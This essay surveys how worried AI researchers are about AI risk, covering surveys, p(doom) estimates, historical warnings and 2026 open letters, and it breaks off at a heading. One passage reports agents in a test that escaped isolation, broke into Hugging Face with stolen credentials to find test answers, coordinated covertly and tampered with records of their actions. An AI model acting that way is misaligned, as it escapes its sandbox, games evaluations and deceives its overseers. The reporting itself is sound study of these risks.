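# How worried AI researchers are about AI risk, and whether there is a right level of concern

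## What does it mean for an AI researcher to be concerned about risk?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nearly all current artificial intelligence comes from it. Some researchers in the field think it could kill everyone, while others regard that idea as a fantasy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) illustrates the range of views with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who puts it at effectively zero.

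Since 2016, several surveys have tried to measure the range of opinion about AI risk among researchers. Their results can look contradictory. Some suggest that most researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously, while others suggest that hardly any worry about it. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in who answered and exactly what they were asked.

### Who counts as a researcher

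The machine-learning research community includes everyone who publishes on machine learning or builds systems with it, in universities, companies and public bodies. It has no membership list, so anyone surveying it has to decide where to look for respondents.

One way to find AI researchers to survey is to contact people who publish at leading conferences. The research group AI Impacts did this for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its methods *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which contacted people with recent papers at five conferences and one journal and received 2,778 replies. This method is becoming less complete because frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish less and less at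 these venues. ESPAI's organisers think the 2024 round probably has too few of these companies' staff for that reason, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed a broader group for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They contacted people whose AI papers were on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review or without it, and analysed 4,260 responses. The sample includes scientists from other fields who apply AI tools, and social scientists who study the technology. About one respondent in twenty had a job that involved AI only slightly or not at all.

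Company staff are harder to reach. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom talked openly about human extinction. Palisade found them through its own contacts, most who agreed had something to say, and safety teams were overrepresented. Palisade's staff acknowledge all this, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

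Safety researchers work to find and reduce the dangers of AI systems. Field asked 111 experts how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that people overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The size of the gap is uncertain because the safety group had only about ten people, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Its direction is to be expected, since few people will spend a career on a danger they think is unreal. Survey figures for "AI researchers" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which researchers were asked.

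### What would count as a catastrophe

Those who fear a catastrophe have several different things in mind. One is misuse, in which people use AI as a weapon, to write malware, design a pathogen or run autonomous arms. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals other than the ones their makers meant to give them (researchers call this misalignment) and do great harm because they have become too capable for anyone to stop. A third possibility is more gradual. Governments, companies and armies could hand one decision after another to AI systems until people no longer have much say in what happens. "We are handing over more and more power to it," said David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). These categories overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial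 Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the deliberate use of AI as a weapon from the dangers of the capabilities themselves, but conceded that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or economic collapse, and each study sets its own threshold. Saeri and colleagues, who surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, set theirs at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey from May and June 2026, uses a far higher threshold of more than a tenth of all people, or over 800 million, dying within five years.

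Saeri's panel gave AI with dangerous capabilities, only one of the 24 risks it rated, an average 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% if progress is rapid and 0.08% if it is slow. The two panels may disagree far less than these figures suggest, because they defined catastrophe differently, and a $100 billion loss is much easier to imagine than 800 million deaths.

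Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. A war that killed half of humanity would be a catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors recovered. A world in which everyone lived comfortably under AI systems that nobody could ever overrule might be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. The main ESPAI question covers both extinction and loss of power ("human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"), so a researcher can give a high probability without expecting everyone to die.

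### Five kinds of concern

In this debate, "concern" can mean at least five things: having heard the arguments, assigning the risk a probability, feeling worried, ranking the risk above other problems, and wanting something done about it.

Awareness is the most basic of these, and it is uneven. Field asked his experts about instrumental convergence, a central idea in AI safety, which holds that advanced AI systems with quite different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost anything. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract gives a different figure, that only 21% had heard of it, but this does not match the paper's table.) Yet 77% of the same experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many evidently support concern without knowing one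 of the main arguments for it.

A credence is how probable a person thinks something is, from 0 to 100%. A person's credence in an existential catastrophe caused by AI is informally called p(doom), and people often quote these numbers without a date or an exact definition. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) collects some from company researchers. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no date in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

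The 10%, 50% and 70% figures can't be ranked directly, because the 70% applies only if there is no regulation or slowdown. Someone could accept that figure, think regulation or a slowdown is as likely as not, and believe that either would cut the risk to 10%. Their overall estimate would be 40% (half of 70% plus half of 10%), which is lower than Irving's 50%. Irving's figure is also hard to compare because it has no date, and a 50% chance spread over centuries is a different opinion from a 50% chance by 2035.

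Worry is a feeling, and it need not rise with probability. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, calls that an absurdly high number, and told Palisade's interviewers that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Someone else could give the same estimate and rarely think about it. Surveys mostly measure worry indirectly. O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents what one thing about AI worried them most, which shows what they worry about but not how much. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, which is closer to a judgement than a feeling. They acknowledge that a respondent might choose "extreme concern" because a scenario is likely or because it would be disastrous, and the answers cannot show which.

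A researcher can think a problem is grave and still rank it below others, because it seems far off or because nobody yet knows how to make progress on it. Saeri's panel scored dangerous capabilities joint first of the 24 risks for expected severity. But when the same experts named their top three concerns, only 21.6% included it, about as many as included disinformation (22.1%) and fewer than included weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, just over half of those who answered called the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people actually want, very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

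AI researchers' support for action on risk depends on the action proposed. Grace and colleagues found that 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, while 35% preferred slower AI progress and 38% preferred faster progress. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, a small sample. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that just under 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems down.

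Even a signature on a letter needs interpretation. The Los Angeles Times described a July 2026 letter by employees of the frontier companies as urging the US government to coordinate a global slowdown. The letter's own wording, quoted in Fortune (2026), is more careful. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the government to support an international effort to develop those tools. A researcher could sign that letter without wanting to slow anything today.

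### One researcher, three answers

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, names misinformation as her top worry about AI, and opposes a slowdown in AI development. These views can be consistent. Her 10% estimate has no time limit, and she thinks most of the danger is decades away and will come from kinds of systems nobody has built yet. Misinformation is already here, she is nearly certain it will get worse, and she feels partly responsible because she works on image generation. She opposes a slowdown because she expects careful developers to obey it and careless ones to ignore it, which she thinks would raise the risk of extinction.

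Suppose three pollsters interview a researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. The first asks for that probability and counts her among the alarmed. The second asks for her main worry, which is misinformation, and puts her in a different category from people who fear extinction. The third asks about the pace of AI development and groups her with those who want to press on. All three have recorded her views correctly, and her answers don't contradict one another. One could still argue that a 10% chance of extinction should outweigh any amount of misinformation, but that is a disagreement with how she weighs outcomes.

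### The typical answer and the average answer

The same opinions can also look different depending on whether a survey reports their median or their mean. Suppose five researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0, 1, 5, 20 and 60%. The median is the middle answer when they are put in order, here 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, here 86 divided by 5, or 17.2%. Over two thirds of that sum comes from the researcher who answered 60%. If she changed her answer to 95%, the mean would rise to 24.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

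Real surveys have much the same shape. On the main extinction question in the 2023 ESPAI, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, and a journalist could report either as the view of "the average researcher". The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks. The mean gives weight to the alarmed minority, which is useful if they may know something the others don't. Neither shows how much people disagree, so it helps to also report the share of people above some threshold. In the group of five, two people, or 40%, gave at least 10%. The choice of average also affects how the two expert panels' very different catastrophe figures compare, because Saeri and colleagues reported means and the Forecasting Research Institute reported medians.

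Once we distinguish these meanings, we can ask how researchers' concern has varied over time and between groups, and whether any level of concern is ideal. The second question is harder, partly because concern can be accurate, meaning it fits the evidence, or useful, meaning it leads people to build AI more safely, and it might be only one of these.

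## How has what researchers say in public about AI risk changed since the 1950s?

Researchers began warning that machines might escape human control a few years before anyone used the phrase "artificial intelligence". For decades these warnings came from a few well-known individuals. By 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies and more than a thousand of their staff had signed similar warnings.

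### Early warnings, 1951 to 1965

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, gave a talk in Manchester around 1951 called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He thought that once machines could think, they would soon overtake people, and said, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk from the same year, he mentioned cutting the power at strategic moments. He took the danger seriously but saw little reason to hurry, saying that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

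Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician who studied control and feedback in machines and animals, was more specific about what could go wrong. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) discussed a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which learned from experience until it could beat Samuel himself. Wiener inferred that people might not understand what a fast machine that learned was doing in time to stop it, so they should make sure that the purpose they gave it was one they really wanted. Researchers now call this the alignment problem. Samuel published a rebuttal the same year, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and can only do what people tell it to do.

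I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, added the idea of runaway progress in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He was hopeful at the time, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in old age that he suspected the word "survival" in that claim should be replaced by "extinction".

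### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The writings of Turing, Wiener and Good don't show what their colleagues thought. The field made its first organised attempt to state a view only in 2008, when Eric Horvitz set up a panel on long-term AI futures. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scholarly society for AI. The panel held its main meeting in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

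Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, published an interim report that August. They wrote that the panel was generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control over AI systems. Some panellists wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explain why scientists felt comfortable. But the panel saw value in more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected results.

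In 2009 leading researchers proposed to reassure the public about an intelligence explosion. Seventeen years later Horvitz co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which argues that preparing for one should be an urgent priority for governments. Its 22 authors also include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but they think AI systems could automate most AI research within a few years and that progress might then speed up radically. This doesn't show exactly how far Horvitz himself has moved, because the 2009 report summarised a group discussion and the 2026 paper is a joint text.

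### The dispute of 2014–16

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought AI risk to a wide audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that people might be unable to control a machine far more intelligent than themselves once it existed, so they would have to work out how to control it beforehand. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk voiced similar fears, and journalists started asking AI researchers whether they agreed.

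In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter called *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories asked for more research on making AI systems do what people want. The letter referred to "potential pitfalls" and did not mention extinction. Thousands signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. The wording was acceptable both to Hinton and Bengio, who eight years later were among the best-known researchers warning about AI risk, and to LeCun, who was by then among the best-known sceptics.

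In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. This became the sceptics' most quoted line. He meant that it was too early to work on the problem, since people can hardly solve the problems of a settlement that doesn't exist yet.

Some observers thought that sceptics and believers in AI risk were closer than they sounded. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) summarised a review of prominent researchers' opinions by the blogger Scott Alexander. He found that both groups opposed panic and bans, and that the believers wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, which the sceptics were happy to see happen. Alexander deliberately profiled only prestigious researchers who had made strong statements, so his review is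 weak evidence about the rest of the field. It does show that a ban was outside the range of respectable opinion in 2015, even among worried researchers.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the AAAI, senior researchers whom the society has honoured, when they thought we would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review in September 2016 under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

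Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Someone who expected it in 2050 and thought it might kill everyone would have ticked "more than 25 years", and Etzioni would have counted that person as unworried. They also cited an earlier survey by Bostrom and a colleague, in which more than half of respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

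Dafoe and Russell were right that the headline didn't follow from the data, but the poll does show that in 2016 most of the senior researchers who replied thought superintelligence was at least a generation away. Someone who believes that has less reason to worry today.

In January 2017, researchers at another Asilomar meeting, organised by the Future of Life Institute, agreed on a list of principles, one of which called for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of the participants supported. jbkjr's *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* quotes a New York Times report in which Etzioni, still unconvinced, told an audience that the case for worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. He said the people who took Musk's side were philosophers,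 social scientists and writers.

### 2023: a pause letter and a single sentence

By the spring of 2023 that was no longer true. In March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and Russell signed, and the letter eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures. The institute checked names poorly at first, and LeCun had to deny that he had signed.

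Hinton didn't sign the pause letter, but in May he left Google so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In 2015 he had told Raffi Khatchadourian, for the New Yorker profile *The Doomsday Invention*, that he didn't expect such machines before 2070. He was already gloomy then about what governments would do with AI, so his view of timing had changed more than his view of whether AI could be dangerous.

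Bengio's views changed in a similar way. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other researchers used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or a couple of decades. Both men had spent their careers on the methods behind the new systems, so they were hard to dismiss as outsiders who misunderstood the technology.

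The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the shortest of the statements at the end of May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. Because the statement proposed no specific measures, people who wanted an immediate halt to AI development could sign it alongside people who planned to keep building AI faster than anyone else.

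That autumn Bengio and Russell met Chinese colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, at Ditchley Park near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes their warning that uncontrolled development could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity". Some prominent Chinese scientists therefore shared the concern, although a meeting of invited scientists can't show how common it was in China.

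### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Over 800 people signed the statement on the first day, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the total later passed 50,000 and that the signatories included five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time.

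Hinton and Bengio now supported a ban, which both camps had rejected ten years earlier. But the signatories also included politicians, artists and religious leaders, and the heads of the frontier companies did not sign, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of opinion among AI researchers. Press reports also made the demand less clear. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) replaced superintelligence with artificial general intelligence (AGI). That term usually means a system about as capable as a person, so a ban on it would cover much more.

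### July 2026: a break-in and a staff statement

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, using software and sometimes the internet. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards removed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, drawing on OpenAI's account, explains that the agents found an unknown flaw in a piece of network software and used it to work their way to a machine with internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to get in.

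According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The Los Angeles Times puts the number at 700. Nobody was hurt, but the incident gave researchers a case to examine after years of arguing about whether AI systems would ever behave like this.

On 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government only to help develop tools to pace AI, and they did not mention extinction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said that they did not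 want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

So the request was milder than that of the 2023 pause letter, but the signatories were striking. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Krakovna, who had summarised the sceptics and believers in 2015, also signed and was by then a research scientist at Google. In 2015 most of the leading warnings had come from people outside the companies, or from people who thought the danger was far off.

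The timing suggests that the Hugging Face break-in helped the statement gather signatures, but the statement doesn't mention the break-in and focuses on automated research. David Krueger told Nolan he guessed that many signatories felt a general unease with many causes.

### September to December 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so his job was to make models more capable rather than to look for dangers. In seven posts on X he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as for the resignation of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that safety had taken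 a back seat to products.

Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction at more than 10%, but news reports disagree about the time limit on that estimate. The Los Angeles Times has "within the next decade" (to about 2036) in its article and "this decade" (to about 2030) in the summary above it.

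Joe Benton, who had recently left a safety team at Anthropic, published his reasons for leaving three days after Coxon did. In a post quoted by the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), he wrote that safety researchers feel trapped between stopping, which would let less conscientious people take their place, and continuing, which may mean taking part in enormous harm.

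The next day, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which went further than the July statement by saying that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had persuaded him that a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could be catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

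Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he wrote, provide a wealth of information about what goes wrong, and studying them for another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a partial defence of Ng's position in 2015, since both men saw little use in working on a danger before the relevant systems exist, but Amodei thought those systems now existed.

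Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay, Business Standard reported. President Trump, however, called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said a slowdown would only benefit China, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026).

Later that month Palisade Research released its interviews with current and former AI company researchers on frominside.ai. Several of the researchers were more critical of their employers than Amodei had been of the industry. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports complaints that the companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Geoffrey Irving, one of the participants, thought the companies exaggerated how much they needed one another's agreement before slowing down, and said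 that anyone doing something very dangerous should just slow down.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI systems from human feedback and had worried about AI for many years, went further in November. He told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *"Sock puppets"*, 2026). In September he had already spoken of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

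Amodei's tone was calmer in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi quotes him as writing that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote a well-known AI safety paper in 2016. Ten years later they both wanted more caution, but they described the danger very differently.

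### Estimates by named researchers

Several of these researchers have also given numerical estimates of the risk. Christiano published his in an April 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*. Bengio gave his to Australia's ABC, Hinton to BBC Radio 4, and Amodei at an Axios event. The estimates from Hubinger and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind are described earlier.

| Researcher | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Time limit |
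|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | None given |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future, by any route | Within 10 years of building powerful AI |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | About 20% | AI turns out catastrophic | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
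| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | More than 10% | Human extinction | The next decade, or this decade |
| Neel Nanda | September 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | None given |

Christiano's figures of 22% and 46% come from the same post. He also put the chance that most humans would die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20%, and only about half of that came from an AI takeover. A reporter could have given his p(doom) as 20, 22 or 46% without misquoting him. His 2026 lecture is hard to compare with these numbers because it described the risk as "high" rather than as a percentage. But a *high* risk within three years is surely more alarming than the 22% chance of a takeover, with no deadline, that he gave in 2023.

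Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls percentages of this kind "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. He thinks people can still control the situation, though he also wants governments to regulate. The table partly supports his criticism, because no two people in it have clearly answered the same question. It also lists people who had attracted attention by being worried, so averaging their figures would not show what researchers in general think.

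### What a signature proves

An open letter can show that people were willing to sign a particular statement. When the signatories are famous, that alone is informative. If the chief scientists of rival companies publicly agree that AI might advance faster than people can control it, the concern is no longer limited to philosophers and science-fiction writers.

Letters are much weaker evidence about how common a view is. Etzioni reported how many fellows he asked, so readers can work out that 113 didn't answer. Nobody has published how many employees heard about the *Pacing the Frontier* statement and declined to sign it, or how many never heard about it.

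On the day the statement appeared, the AI researcher Andrew Trask used staff numbers from LinkedIn to roughly estimate how many employees had signed at each company. He found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, as reported by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. These percentages don't measure agreement. If only a quarter of OpenAI's 10,473 employees had heard of the statement by then, the company's 350 signatures would be about 13% of those who could have signed, and many of the others might have agreed but been too busy or too cautious to sign. The differences between companies are also hard to interpret, because Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders signed, which made it safe for their employees to sign and perhaps a little awkward not to.

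The staff numbers and the list of names also include people who aren't researchers, though headlines such as *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* (Shivam) suggest otherwise. A copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer among its 1,134 signatories.

Organisers of public statements choose words that will attract signatures, and the better they do this, the less we can learn from each signature. thezvi praises the July statement for being worded this way. Its drafters asked for preparation but not action, wrote "pacing" where earlier letters had "pause", and left out the full scale of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, complained that phrases such as "address emerging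 risks" let readers think of today's hacking incidents while signatories think of the end of humanity.

The comments that 70 signatories left in akrolsmir's copy show that people with very different views could accept the wording. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were most likely, but that the chance of catastrophe was high enough to prepare for. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead.

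The signatories of the 2023 pause letter had a similar range of views. Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, contacted the first hundred to ask why they had signed. Relatively few of those who answered were worried about a looming threat to humanity, according to a Wired article by Will Knight that August. The letter is better described as a joint statement by people who disliked the speed of AI development for different reasons, though journalists had widely treated it as a warning of doom.

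Even when read carefully, a record made of open letters will also make a field look more worried than it is, unless many worried people stay silent for fear of the consequences. People who think there is an emergency have a reason to write letters and collect signatures, while those who think the subject is overblown usually get on with their work.

Some researchers have reasons to keep quiet. Hinton wanted to leave Google before he spoke freely. In 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign a promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. A few weeks later 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns about risk. Several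 of them signed anonymously. In akrolsmir's copy of the July 2026 list, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, also signed anonymously, although the companies' own leaders had signed the same text. Some may just have wanted to avoid attention online, but others probably thought that signing under their own names could harm them.

### The marketing charge

Sceptics suspect the opposite problem, that company staff exaggerate their worry because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and this attracts investors. Prothom Alo notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to sell shares to the public soon after the warnings of September 2026. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the common readings of Amodei's essay, although he takes Amodei's worries at face value. When Amodei published an earlier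 essay on AI risk in January 2026, Quartz described the warning as coming from a podium "built out of venture capital".

Some critics also suspect that the companies want rules that would keep out smaller competitors. In 2023, Ng said that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that cynics were saying much the same.

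Some evidence supports these suspicions. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the July statement, so it was not purely a protest by worried employees. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", meaning that no company would have to fall behind by being careful. A smaller company could fairly reply that slowing down together would also preserve the leaders' lead.

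Researchers accused of using AI risk as marketing reply that the pressure is to understate it. "This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote in his resignation thread, quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit to more fear in private. The Jerusalem Post reports that the people in Palisade's videos also said their concern was sincere and not marketing. These statements can't settle the question by themselves, because outsiders can't check private conversations and anyone accused of marketing would deny it.

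What people gain or lose by speaking is better evidence of whether their warnings are marketing. Hinton gave up his position at Google, and Bengio is a university professor with no AI product to sell. Coxon gave up his job and publicly said that his former employer was behaving irresponsibly, which makes advertising an unlikely motive. Anonymous signatories get no publicity. Turing, Wiener and Good also expressed the worry long before today's AI products existed. The charge of marketing is stronger against chief executives and companies that officially endorse warnings, because they benefit most directly if investors believe that their technology is about to change the world.

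The Jerusalem Post also mentions Anthropic's plan to warn prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The plan gives neither side much support, because a company that sells shares has to disclose serious risks, and its lawyers have good reason to list every one they can think of. Safety nonprofits also have something to gain, since they raise money and recruit staff partly by persuading people that the danger is real. A sceptic who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his interests should therefore discount theirs at least a little.

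Proving that researchers' warnings about AI aren't marketing would show only that the researchers believe what they say. I. J. Good had no product to sell in 1965 and sincerely thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, but no one did.

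## What have repeated surveys of published AI researchers found?

Open letters attract people who want to be heard, so finding out what the rest of a field thinks requires asking a broad group of researchers the same questions more than once. AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has come closest to this with its ESPAI surveys. These surveys are the source of many headlines about how likely "AI researchers" think human extinction is.

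### The risk questions

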